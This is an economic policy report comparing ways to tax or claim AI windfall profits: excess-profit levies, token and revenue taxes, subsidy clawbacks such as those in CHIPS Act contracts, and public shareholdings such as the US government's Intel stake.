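The European Union used this formula in 2022 for companies in oil, gas, coal and refining. B was the average for 2018 to 2021, g was 20 percent, and member states had to charge at least 33 percent or adopt an equivalent tax. A refiner whose profit rose from an average of €1 billion to €2 billion had an excess of €0.8 billion and owed at least €264 million.

This definition works badly for a young AI company that has only made losses. Suppose a developer loses $10 billion a year for four years and then earns $12 billion. The EU rule treats a negative average profit as zero, so the whole $12 billion would count as excess, even though the company would still have $28 billion of losses to recover. By contrast, a company that earned monopoly profits throughout the base years owes nothing if its profits stay at that level.

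Updating the base years would eventually free even new monopolies from the levy. If a company's profit jumps from $10 billion to $50 billion a year and stays there, and B is the average of the previous four years, the yearly excess falls from $38 billion to $26 billion, $14 billion, $2 billion and then zero.

Another definition subtracts a set return on the money invested in the business. With capital K and an allowed return ρ, the excess is

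E = π − ρK.

A company that earns $40 billion on $100 billion of capital has an excess of $30 billion if the allowed return is 10 percent. This excess comes closer to economic rent, but capital is hard to measure for an AI developer. Accountants usually treat the cost of training a model as an expense of the year rather than an investment, so measured capital leaves out much of what the company has spent unless the statute adds it back.

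K also leaves out what other companies spent on failed attempts. In the earlier example of ten laboratories that each spent $1 billion, the one that succeeded needed a $10 billion profit to make the ten attempts worthwhile. An allowance of 10 percent on its own $1 billion exempts only $0.1 billion. The other $9.9 billion counts as excess, although all of it is quasi-rent.

The third option is the one in the levy example used earlier, which allows a set profit margin. With revenue R and an allowed margin h, the excess is

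E = π − hR.

The windfall company in that example had an excess of $300 billion. The tax office needs only this year's accounts to calculate this. However, the formula treats a company that owns expensive data centres the same as one that rents them, although the owner needs a higher margin to repay its investors.

The table applies the three definitions to invented companies, with g at 20 percent and both ρ and h at 10 percent. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

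| Company | Revenue | Profit | Capital | Past average profit | Excess over past average | Excess over return on capital | Excess over margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | 200 | 120 | 150 | 110 | 0 | 105 | 100 |
| Cloud company | 300 | 90 | 400 | 60 | 18 | 50 | 60 |
| Young AI developer | 60 | 12 | 30 | −10 | 12 | 9 | 6 |

The chip designer earns 60 cents on every dollar of sales and is the most likely of the three to be earning rent, but it has no excess profit when measured against its past profit. If the statute added the developer's $40 billion of earlier losses to its capital, the developer's excess over the allowed return would fall from $9 billion to $5 billion.

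During the Second World War, the US excess-profits tax let most established companies calculate their normal profits from either past earnings or invested capital, whichever gave them the lower tax bill.

### What earlier windfall taxes raised

The US Congress passed the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax in 1980, as the government was lifting controls on oil prices. Despite its name, it taxed the price of oil. For most oil from older wells, large companies owed 70 percent of the difference between the selling price and a base price of about $13 a barrel, which rose with inflation. On a barrel that sold for $30, they owed $11.90, whether it had cost them $2 or $10 to produce.

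The Congressional Research Service puts the tax's gross revenue at about $80 billion, compared with a forecast of $393 billion. Companies could deduct the tax from their ordinary taxable income, which cut the net gain to about $38 billion, compared with a forecast of $175 billion. The forecasters had assumed that oil prices would keep rising, but prices began to fall in 1981 and collapsed in 1986. Congress repealed the tax in 1988. The tax applied only to oil from American wells, and the Service estimates that it reduced domestic production by between 1 and 8 percent.

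In 2010 the Australian government proposed a 40 percent tax on mining profits above a normal return, with the state bearing a matching share of losses. Mining companies campaigned against it, the prime minister lost his job, and his successor negotiated a weaker version with the three largest companies. The Minerals Resource Rent Tax began in July 2012 and covered only iron ore and coal. The government expected A$2 billion in the first year but collected A$126 million in the first six months. A new government repealed the tax in 2014.

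Falling iron ore and coal prices explain part of the gap, and the negotiated terms explain much of the rest. Companies could subtract the royalties they paid to the Australian states and deduct the market value of their existing mines over many years. A mine's market value depends on the profits investors expect from it, so this deduction exempted most of the rent they already foresaw. An AI levy with a similar deduction would tax only profits above those already reflected in share prices. That would be fair to people who bought their shares recently, but it would not tax the gains founders have already made.

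The European Commission expected about €25 billion from the 2022 levy on fossil fuel companies. It expected another €117 billion from a temporary cap of €180 per megawatt-hour on what power plants with low running costs, such as wind farms and nuclear stations, could earn. Wholesale electricity prices were below the cap for most of its seven months, so governments collected only a small fraction of the €117 billion.

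Spain replaced the EU's levy with a charge of 1.2 percent on the sales of large energy companies. It expected about €2 billion a year and collected about €1.6 billion in 2023. Sales fell less than profit margins when prices dropped, so the forecast was much more accurate than those for the taxes on price or rent. Spain's energy companies objected that they would owe the charge whether or not they had made a windfall.

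The United Kingdom added a 25 percent levy to the existing 40 percent tax on North Sea oil and gas profits in May 2022. It had no threshold, so it applied to all profits, not only excess ones. The government expected about £5 billion in the first twelve months, but receipts in the tax year to March 2023 were about £2.6 billion, even though it raised the rate to 35 percent in January. Some payments were not yet due, and gas prices had fallen since the summer. Companies could also save about 91 pence in tax for every pound they invested in new production. By the end of 2024 the government had raised the rate to 38 percent and moved the levy's end date from 2025 to 2030. Investors in other industries could reasonably conclude that a temporary levy may be extended.

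Norway already taxed oil and gas profits at 78 percent, so it did not need a new tax on them in 2022. The state bears a similar share of the costs, through deductions and refunds that work much like the loss offset described earlier. When Russia cut its gas exports to Europe and prices soared, the state's net income from petroleum reached almost 1.3 trillion kroner, several times what its budget had assumed. That figure includes income from the state's own oil fields and dividends from the oil company Equinor, as well as tax.

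Norway's forecast was as wrong as the others, but it underestimated revenue. Legislators in the United States and Australia acted when prices were high, and most of the revenue they expected depended on prices staying high. Norway's tax was in place before the boom, so it applied throughout. For an AI levy, being permanent probably matters more than exactly how excess profit is defined, since nobody knows when the largest profits will come or how long they will last.

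### Taxes on AI revenue and tokens

An excess-profits levy would collect little from AI developers today. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Their suppliers are highly profitable, and Ramzanali calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Most of the revenue from an industry-wide levy would therefore come at first from companies that sell chips, cloud computing and advertising.

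Many of the 2026 proposals instead tax the use of AI. On 6 August, three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would put an excise tax on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (Digital Policy Alert, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced*, 2026). Osmonbekov reports that a developer would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. These rates would apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would increase as unemployment rises above that level.

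If a company sold all its tokens at full value, the revenue tax would always be higher than the token tax. The token tax is higher only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen if a company gave most of its service away to gain customers or sold it cheaply to an affiliate. Including tokens therefore protects the tax against low prices, provided that the tax office can value unsold tokens.

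Under a 3 percent revenue tax, OpenAI would have owed $300 million on its $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The windfall company in the earlier example would owe $30 billion on its $1 trillion of revenue, compared with $75 billion under the 25 percent levy on excess profit. However, the revenue tax starts years earlier than the levy.

Raising the rate with unemployment makes the tax work like insurance against job loss. But unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. A financial crisis, for example, would raise the rate just as customers were cutting their spending, and developers would owe more because of a crisis they had not caused.

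Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The levy would have cost Anthropic about $509 million in the third quarter of 2026, a fifth of its adjusted profit. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment above 10 percent within a few years. In a January 2026 essay, he argued for progressive taxation, either of everyone or of AI companies in particular.

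Other proposals would charge for tokens directly, such as the investor Mark Cuban's suggestion of a fixed federal charge per token. Dave Friedman objects that the price of a token has fallen about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge soon becomes either trivial or ruinous. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens is a 1 percent tax when they sell for $10. If the price fell to 5 cents a year later, the same charge would be a 200 percent tax.

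A levy set as a percentage of the price avoids this problem. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed adding 10 percent to what companies pay for tokens and reserving the money for workers who lose their jobs. He chose a rate close to what US employers pay in payroll tax, so that work done by AI would be taxed at a similar rate.

Friedman also points out that developers decide what a token is. Each company writes its own program for cutting text into tokens. A company that made its tokens twice as long would halve its bill under a fixed charge per token without changing its service. Revenue is harder to redefine, but the tax office still has to decide which revenue comes from AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether a search engine's results count as AI, since they indirectly produce data for training models. The same question arises when a company adds an AI assistant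 to its office software and charges one price for the package.

### Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly first described the AI Horizon Fund in *AI for America*, a plan published in September 2025. The fund would pay for worker training, stronger electricity grids and clean water. Kelly suggested raising the money through charges based on the use of public resources, on profit from AI-powered advertising tools or on "AI-based revenue windfalls", but did not set any rates.

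A year later he introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which settled on the taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits described earlier. The bill would give the fund an initial $30 billion, to be repaid to the Treasury over time, according to Roll Call. Unemployment benefits would rise to at least 75 percent of a worker's wage for 26 weeks. Kelly's office did not answer Roll Call's question about how much the taxes would raise.

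Repaying $30 billion would take all the revenue from a 3 percent tax on $1 trillion of sales, or from a 25 percent levy on $120 billion of excess profit. A worker who had earned $1,000 a week would receive $19,500 in benefits over the 26 weeks, so a million such workers would cost $19.5 billion, although existing unemployment insurance would cover part of this. The tax on advertising may be the most useful at first, because large advertising companies already have plenty of revenue.

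The bill defines a unit of computational processing as 10 kilobytes of binary data, as Leahey (2026) notes in a post about the bill's "odd choices". Ten kilobytes of English text is roughly 1,700 words, while a 5-megabyte picture would count as 500 units. A request for a picture could therefore be taxed hundreds of times more than a legal analysis that used more computing power and replaced a day of a lawyer's work. Counting data prevents developers from shrinking the tax base by redefining tokens, but file size is a poor measure of computing cost, profit or lost jobs.

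Combining a tax on use with one on excess profit is better than using either alone, because they collect at different stages of a company's life. A statute could charge whichever is higher, as the House bill does with tokens and revenue. With a 3 percent tax on revenue and a 25 percent levy on profit above a 10 percent margin, the two charges are equal at a 22 percent margin. A struggling developer would pay the revenue tax, and the windfall company, with its 40 percent margin, would pay the full $75 billion profit levy.

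Tax bills can also pass Congress more easily than most AI regulation. Faivre and Cen explain that the Senate can pass major tax measures by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while opponents can block most other bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Kelly's bill and the House bill would therefore need fewer votes from opponents than a new safety law.

### AI for consumers and AI for production

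The proposals above differ in whom they would tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that this matters more than whether the tax is on tokens or revenue. They support taxing AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription, and oppose taxing AI that companies use to produce other things. The article discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

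Suppose a bank can process a batch of loan applications with AI for $100 or with older software for $102. A 3 percent levy raises the price of AI to $103, so the bank keeps the older software. The country spends $2 more than necessary on the work, and the government collects nothing. A tax may also lead a person who pays for a chatbot to plan a holiday to buy less of it, but no company switches to a worse production method.

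Korinek and Lockwood would therefore charge a token tax only on retail sales and exempt sales between businesses. The exemption would also prevent the repeated taxation described earlier for OpenAI and Microsoft. They would allow a tax on a robot delivery to someone's home but not on the robot itself, and they oppose taxes on computing power, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Amodei's levy would apply to all revenue from the use of models, including sales to businesses.

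A retail tax is a doubtful way to claim a windfall, though, because customers may pay part of it. In the earlier example of a 20 percent royalty, the company owed $17.50 per customer and recovered $7.50 of that by raising its price. A developer that sells mainly to businesses would also owe almost nothing.

Korinek and Lockwood would capture the windfall itself through company tax and public shareholdings. They argue that company tax can capture rent if it lets companies deduct depreciation and interest, so that the normal return goes untaxed. The levy on consumers would then replace some of the lost tax on wages.

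They would revisit the question if AI systems began running companies by themselves and reinvesting nearly everything they earned. Such companies might report little taxable profit and sell little to human consumers, so the state might have to tax the resources they accumulate. Growiec and colleagues, who expect hardware to earn nearly all income eventually, put more weight on taxing capital, including computers and robots. The disagreement is partly about timing. A tax on data centres would slow construction now, while companies are still deciding how many to build, but would become a more important source of revenue once data centres earned most of the country's income.

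### A simulated levy on AI value

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests several of these taxes in a country that buys its AI from abroad. The foreign owner charges local companies a licence fee, which they deduct from their taxable profit, so the model's corporate tax has little to tax. In the main version, the owner's markup is a quarter of the value produced in office and other cognitive work, which gives it a rent of about 13 percent of the country's output.

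A 10 percent levy on AI value collects 3.7 percent of output, so its base is about 37 percent of output. The rent is only about 13 percent of output, so nearly two-thirds of what the levy taxes is ordinary income from running the AI. A 15 percent tax on income from robots collects 1.5 percent of output and does not tax the rent. A 30 percent charge on the licence fee paid abroad collects 4 percent of output, but tax treaties usually cap such charges at much lower rates.

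These results assume that the owner supplies the same amount of AI whatever the tax. When the model instead lets the owner supply less as its after-tax rent falls, raising the levy in steps from zero to 40 percent reduces output to about 78 percent of its untaxed level. Revenue is 5 to 25 percent lower than it would be without this response, but it still rises with every increase in the rate. The simulation therefore contradicts the claim that such a tax destroys its own base. It also suggests that a very high rate does more harm than good, because a 40 percent levy would collect less than 15 percent of output even if revenue grew in full proportion to the rate, while output would fall by about 22 percent.

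The 22 percent figure is more an illustration than a forecast. No country has taxed AI in this way, so the assumed strength of the owner's response comes from studies of how ordinary investment reacts to its cost. The model also limits how much damage the levy can do in each period, because the losses would otherwise build up to implausible levels. Without that limit, revenue might start to fall at a levy rate below 40 percent.

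The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the amounts. It stays the same when the owner's markup varies from 10 to 40 percent, and the levy on AI value always collects more than the robot tax. The rent could be far larger than 13 percent of output. In the model, it reaches about a quarter of output if AI companies gain more power over prices as the economy comes to depend on them, and it approaches half if they also take over work from other companies. The rent could also be smaller, because the model assumes that developers will eventually earn a lasting markup, and competition could instead force prices down.

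If the owners live in the same country, as most do in the United States, the rent becomes part of residents' wealth. A wealth tax can then reach it, which makes a levy on AI revenue less necessary.

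## Clawbacks and upside sharing in subsidy contracts

A levy needs a new law, but a government that already subsidises a company can write its claim into the subsidy contract. Chip factories are the main AI-related example, because the United States and the EU have both subsidised them heavily.

### Two clauses in one contract

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) promised the chipmaker up to $7.865 billion in CHIPS Act money for factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. As first signed, it contained both a clawback and upside sharing.

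The clawback let the US Department of Commerce recover grant money, regardless of Intel's profits, if Intel failed to finish a project by a fixed date or stopped using a factory to make chips. It also applied if Intel sold equipment bought with the grant without reinvesting the proceeds, or had certain dealings with countries the US treats as a security concern.

The upside-sharing clause applied to the projects in Arizona, New Mexico and Ohio, and only if they earned far more than Intel had forecast.

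### How the CHIPS Act clause works

NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the CHIPS incentives programme, set the rules in its *Notice of Funding Opportunity CHIPS Incentives Program Commercial Fabrication Facilities*. Each applicant had to forecast a factory's cash flows over its whole useful life, usually at least 20 years. Officials checked the forecast against market data and similar projects, and used it to help set the grant. A company that received more than $150 million had to share part of any cash flow above an agreed threshold, set higher than the forecast. Officials could waive this requirement in exceptional cases.

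Intel's contract gives the calculation. Let F be all the cash a project has generated so far, after running costs and investment but before debt payments. Let T be the threshold, s the government's share and D what the company has already paid under the clause. Each year the company owes

s × (F − T) − D,

or nothing if the result is negative. Total payments can't exceed 75 percent of the grant money the company has received and not returned.

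The percentages are redacted in Intel's published contract, but *Semiconductors* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gives figures for the programme. By July 2025, 27 of the 40 funded projects had upside-sharing agreements. Among projects whose terms were fixed, the median first threshold was $7.7 billion (ranging from about $3 million to $29.2 billion), and the median government share was 22 percent (ranging from 2 to 31 percent). The median grant for these projects was $825 million.

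A project with all three median values would start paying the government once it had generated $7.7 billion and would reach its cap of $619 million at about $10.5 billion. If it generated $50 billion, the government would still get $619 million, compared with $9.3 billion without a cap.

Because the formula uses running totals, a bad year reduces later payments. If the project's total were $1 billion above the threshold, the company would owe $220 million. If losses then pulled the total below the threshold, the government would keep that money, but the company would owe nothing more until the total passed its earlier peak.

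Once a project had earned back its costs, Intel's accountant had to certify the calculation every year, and officials could inspect the books. Intel also had to report changes in how it divided costs among its businesses. Those changes matter because Intel makes many chips for itself, so a factory's cash flow depends partly on what Intel charges itself.

The government has almost certainly collected nothing so far. Only one of the 40 projects was complete by July 2025, and a new chip factory takes years to earn back its cost.

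### Who writes the forecast

GAO reports that Commerce officials set the thresholds well above projected profits and generally did not expect payments. They wanted the clause to discourage companies from understating their projected profits to request larger grants.

The clause penalizes only large understatements in a company's forecast. Suppose the threshold is one and a half times the forecast and the government takes 22 percent of anything above it. A company that expects to earn $6 billion but forecasts $5 billion gets a threshold of $7.5 billion, so if it earns $6 billion, it pays nothing. If it forecasts only $3 billion, the threshold is $4.5 billion and it owes $330 million on the same earnings. It still comes out ahead if the lower forecast raised its grant by more than $330 million.

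As further protection, Commerce checked the forecasts itself and generally aimed to keep grants between 5 and 15 percent of a project's capital spending. These measures probably did more than the upside-sharing clause to hold down the grants.

### The EU's claw-back

The EU's rules for "important projects of common European interest" use the word "claw-back" to mean upside sharing. Such projects are cross-border ventures that member states may subsidise although EU law generally restricts such aid. Under the European Commission's *Criteria for the analysis of the compatibility with the internal market* (2021), aid for such a project can't exceed its funding gap, the amount by which the project falls short of the return the company needs.

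Suppose a factory costs €1 billion in 2022, and the company expects it to bring in €1.2 billion in 2027. If the company needs a 10 percent return, that €1.2 billion is worth only €745 million in 2022, so the funding gap is €255 million. The claw-back compares this forecast with the actual result. Under terms published by the Dutch agency that handles such subsidies (RVO, 2022), past cash flows are compounded at the company's cost of capital, so a 2027 calculation multiplies a sum from 2022 by 1.1⁵. If the factory brings in €1.5 billion, the surplus is €300 million.

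The Commission may require the state to take a share of such a surplus, but only where the company's return exceeds its cost of capital. The terms must be set in advance and leave the company a strong incentive to do well. Small and medium-sized companies, including most start-ups, are normally exempt.

A claw-back can also increase the aid a project needs. Suppose everyone knew in 2022 that the factory had an even chance of bringing in €1.5 billion or €0.9 billion, and that aid of €255 million would make it just worth building on average. If the state takes half the surplus, the company gives up €150 million in the good case and gets nothing back in the bad one, so it won't build. The claw-back would return €75 million on average in 2027, which at 10 percent interest is worth about €47 million in 2022, so the state would have to add that much to the initial aid to get the factory built.

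When the aid really is the minimum needed, upside sharing earns the state nothing on average, and the state makes money only if the forecast was too pessimistic.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's forecasts are too pessimistic. The campaign group Transport & Environment argues that funding-gap calculations reward inefficient projects, since higher costs mean a larger gap, and invite companies to seek excessive aid. The Commission asks for board presentations and other internal documents to check the forecasts, but the company still knows its business better than officials do.

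The claw-back has probably returned little or nothing so far. Under the Dutch terms, the calculation runs to the last year of the original forecast, which may be well into the 2030s.

### Two nuclear deals

The UK government used a similar clause for Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England. The National Audit Office's *Hinkley Point C* (2017) reports that the contract guarantees the plant £92.50 per megawatt-hour, in 2012 prices, for 35 years. When the market price is lower, consumers pay the difference. Investors expected to earn about 9 percent a year after tax.

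Under terms the European Commission approved in 2014 for the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, the public gets 30 percent of the gains once the investors' return passes 11.4 percent and 60 percent once it passes 13.5 percent, mainly through a lower guaranteed price for the plant's electricity. The public also gets at least half of any savings on construction costs. It has received nothing under either provision because the plant is still under construction and has cost far more than planned.

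The gain-share did not protect consumers from the biggest change in the deal's cost. According to the National Audit Office, the expected top-up payments rose from £6 billion to £30 billion after the government agreed the main terms in 2013. A gain-share depends on what investors earn, and a subsidy can become more expensive without increasing those earnings.

A government can also share losses, as a tax with loss offset does, but that gives investors less reason to control costs. At Sizewell C, the next British nuclear plant, cost overruns up to a set limit reduce investors' returns by at most 1.6 percentage points, according to World Nuclear News' *Risks of novel Sizewell C financing model must be monitored*. Auditors were unsure how strongly this would encourage investors to keep costs down.

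In October 2025, the US government agreed on an uncapped claim with the reactor builder Westinghouse and its owners, Brookfield and Cameco. According to the companies' announcement on Business Wire, the government will receive 20 percent of any cash that Westinghouse pays its owners beyond a total of $17.5 billion. In return, it will arrange financing and help with permits for new reactors. The claim takes effect only after the government makes a final investment decision and signs contracts for at least $80 billion of reactors, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Government announces game-changing nuclear partnership with Westinghouse, Brookfield and Cameco*.

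The Westinghouse claim covers the whole company rather than one project, and it doesn't depend on a company forecast. But the threshold for payment is high. Brookfield and Cameco bought Westinghouse in 2023 for about $8 billion, and if Westinghouse paid them $1 billion a year, the government would wait more than 17 years for its first payment. The government can't have received anything yet.

As a faster route, the government may require a stock-market listing and convert its claim if, by 2029, the listing is expected to value Westinghouse at $30 billion or more. On the same 20 percent terms, the claim would be worth $2.5 billion at a $30 billion valuation.

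| Contract | Base | Payment starts | Public share | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | Project's total cash flow | Median $7.7 billion | Median 22% | 75% of the grant |
| EU claw-back | Project's surplus over forecast | Above the company's cost of capital | Set for each project | Part of the aid |
| Hinkley Point C | Investors' return | 11.4% a year | 30%, then 60% | None |
| Westinghouse | Cash paid to owners | $17.5 billion | 20% | None |

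### Do governments enforce clawbacks?

Governments sometimes recover money from companies that break promises about jobs, often after negotiating the amount down. General Motors accepted more than $60 million in Ohio tax credits on condition that it keep its Lordstown factory running, but it closed the factory in 2019, years earlier than agreed. In 2020 the state ordered it to repay $28 million and spend another $12 million on the local area.

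Wisconsin avoided most of this problem by withholding payment until the company met its targets. In 2017 it offered the electronics maker Foxconn about $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory with up to 13,000 jobs. Foxconn missed its hiring targets, so the state refused to pay the credits. A new contract in 2021 offered $80 million for 1,454 jobs. But local governments had already spent heavily on land, roads and water pipes.

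Two well-known cases can't show how often states enforce these clauses, especially since missed promises are least likely to make the news when nobody pursues them.

Companies in the CHIPS programme also spend their own money first, and Commerce reimburses them when they reach a milestone. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that by April 2026 the companies other than Intel had received about $5 billion of the $23 billion promised to them. Commerce can withhold the rest without suing anyone. The companies had completed 24 milestones, all by the contractual deadline, and nine others were behind their expected dates but not yet overdue. GAO describes no case of Commerce clawing back money from a chip factory.

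Commerce did recover money from Natcast, a nonprofit it had chosen to run a national chip research centre. In August 2025 it cancelled Natcast's $7.4 billion award, arguing that the government had set up the organisation illegally. It got back most of what it had paid out, but Natcast had already spent $64.1 million on leases and other costs.

Officials also have little reason to enforce a clawback on a half-built factory. Taking the money back could end the project, and GAO notes that finding a replacement would take more time and money.

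### Changing the contract afterwards

It is easier for an agency to extend a deadline than to enforce it. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the Commerce Department amended its agreements with 14 companies. It gave one company two more years to finish two projects, along with later clawback dates, so that the company could add a third project that would open sooner.

Commerce also removed upside sharing from two projects and revised it for a third. A company that expects a windfall has a strong incentive to ask for such a change. OpenAI benefited in a similar way when Microsoft accepted a cap on its revenue share. A legislature has to vote to repeal a levy, usually in public, but an agency can give up a contract claim in a private negotiation. GAO withheld some details of the new terms because they were proprietary. Requiring the agency to publish the estimated value of any claim it gives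 up would make it harder to give up claims quietly.

Intel's contract changed the most. In August 2025 the Commerce Department removed Intel's unfinished milestones and declared all the company's projects complete, because Intel had already spent enough on them. The Ohio factory could therefore open years late without triggering the original completion clawback. In exchange, Intel gave the government 9.9 percent of its shares.

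### Support for AI chips and data centres

Nearly 40 percent of the projects in GAO's 2025 review were meant to produce the advanced logic chips used in AI, so the original CHIPS contracts are the closest thing to a public claim on AI hardware. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips, was awarded $6.565 billion in direct funding for its Arizona factories and their workers. Upside sharing is capped at 75 percent of that award, so TSMC could never owe more than about $4.9 billion, however much AI increases its profits.

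Besides grants, companies can claim a federal tax credit worth 35 percent of what they invest in qualifying chip factories, and the government gets no share of the profits in return for the credit. The median CHIPS award covered 14.2 percent of a project's capital spending. A $10 billion factory that received the full credit and a median award would get $4.92 billion from the government and would owe at most about $1.07 billion under upside sharing.

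Since August 2025, Commerce has often asked for shares instead. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025), the department might expect a stake in the chip research projects it funds. That programme also allows royalties and revenue sharing. By June 2026, Commerce had awarded $900 million to three companies, all of which agreed to give it equity. In July it announced another $874 million in preliminary awards for the computing supply chain, again with equity. But it does not always require equity. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that a current call for chip manufacturing projects allows loans, as well as grants that give the government no shares.

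The clearest AI-related example in Europe is a cross-border project to develop cloud computing and edge computing, which processes data close to where people use it. The European Commission approved the project in December 2023. Companies that receive large amounts of aid must return part of it if their projects are very successful, according to the Commission's announcement (reproduced in IEU Monitoring, 2023).

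Data centres in the United States are subsidised mostly through tax breaks. Many states exempt their equipment from sales tax, often on condition that the company invests a minimum amount or creates a few dozen jobs. A state can end the exemption if the company breaks the condition, but it generally has no claim on the profits of the data centre or of the AI developers who rent it.

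## Public shareholdings in AI companies

A state can hold shares without the forecasts and caps that limit upside sharing. If it owns a tenth of a company, it owns a tenth of whatever the company becomes, including products that nobody had planned when the state got its shares. But the state has to get the shares from somebody, and it receives no money until the company pays a dividend or the state sells them.

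### Ways to acquire shares

Suppose a company has 900 million shares worth $100 each, or $90 billion in total, and the state wants to own a tenth of the company.

If the state pays $10 billion for 100 million new shares in a company worth $90 billion, the company is then worth $100 billion, including the new cash. Each share is still worth $100, so the existing owners lose nothing. Public bodies already invest in AI on ordinary terms. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest US public pension plans are in line to profit from Anthropic long before any national fund exists.

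If the company instead donates 100 million new shares, it is still worth $90 billion, now divided among a billion shares worth $90 each. The existing owners have lost $9 billion to the state. A tax paid in stock has the same effect, except that the company has no choice. If the company exchanges shares for a grant, the state is buying them if the grant is new money, but the company is giving them away if it was going to receive the grant anyway.

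A state that buys shares at a fair price pays for the profits investors already expect, so it earns an unusual return only if the company exceeds those expectations. The purchase therefore works as insurance against unexpectedly high profits. The state can share in the gains that founders and early investors have already made only through a gift or a tax.

### Turning shares into money

Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024 (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*), so the US government's stake in the chipmaker brings in no regular income.

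The state can also sell shares. A fund that owned half of a company and sold 5 percent of its holding every year would own about 30 percent of the company after ten years. The holding would still grow in value if the share price rose by more than about 5.3 percent a year. Norway aims to spend about 3 percent of its oil fund a year, which is its estimate of the fund's long-run return after inflation. Korinek and Lockwood reach a similar figure for taxing capital in a more distant future, when AI systems own it themselves. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent a year, because anything the state takes now can't grow.

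A fund that doesn't want to sell its shares can borrow against them, but it then owes interest while the shares may pay nothing. Falling prices are a bigger danger. The US government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion in June 2026 and about $24 billion in November. A fund that had borrowed half their June value would have owed more than the shares were worth by November. The US Treasury can borrow cheaply without pledging shares, so borrowing against shares makes more sense for a separate fund.

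### The Intel swap

In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. The two men met on 11 August, and on 22 August Intel announced that the government would receive 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion price came from grants that Intel had already won, with about $5.7 billion from unpaid CHIPS Act money and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

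The government cancelled the clawback and upside-sharing clauses on the $2.2 billion of CHIPS Act money that Intel had already received before the swap.

The government got no board seat and no special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant that lets it buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its chipmaking business. At November's price of $56.28, using the warrant would earn the government roughly $8 billion at the other shareholders' expense, which gives Intel a strong reason to keep control of its factories.

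Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, while Intel described an $8.9 billion investment. Each description is partly right. If Intel was going to meet all its CHIPS Act milestones, the government would have had to pay it the money anyway and got the shares almost free. If it was going to miss them, the government could have kept much of the money and instead spent it on shares. Intel also gained from the swap, because it got the money at once and no longer had to meet the milestones.

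The new terms are clearly a better claim on a windfall than the old ones. Under the old upside-sharing terms, Intel could never have owed more than about $5.9 billion, even if it had received its whole $7.865 billion CHIPS award and its factories had earned far more than forecast. The government's shares are worth more than that at any price above about $13.60 per share.

On 22 June 2026 Intel's shares closed at a record $140.94. On 2 July Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months", although the paper gain on the government's stake had been about $52 billion even at the record. The shares fell 29 percent in one day after Intel published its forecast in late October. At the close on 6 November the stake was worth 2.75 times what the government had paid, a paper gain of about $15.5 billion.

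About $2 billion of that gain comes from the discount Intel gave, because the shares were worth about $11 billion when the deal was made. The rest comes from the later rise in the share price. Nvidia, which bought Intel shares at $23.28 in a deal that closed in December 2025, had also more than doubled its money by November.

Court documents cast doubt on how freely Intel agreed to the deal. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes Intel's notes of a call between its chief financial officer and David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer. Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary sent to the directors, he said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged Intel to consider how the administration's support could help it, for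 example in dealing with customers.

The board's minutes describe the economic terms as unattractive in their current form, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the board and the Commerce Department, alleging that the directors "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A federal court is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

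Pressuring companies to give up equity may do more harm than owning the shares. A company offered a federal grant now has to allow for the chance that officials will ask for equity before they pay it. This is the hold-up problem again, and the government's gain on Intel makes repeating the demand more tempting.

### The AI proposals of 2026

Trump extended the idea to AI developers in June 2026. On 5 June he told reporters, referring to the public, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he said that a stake in AI companies would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that he planned to meet the companies, but that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in them.

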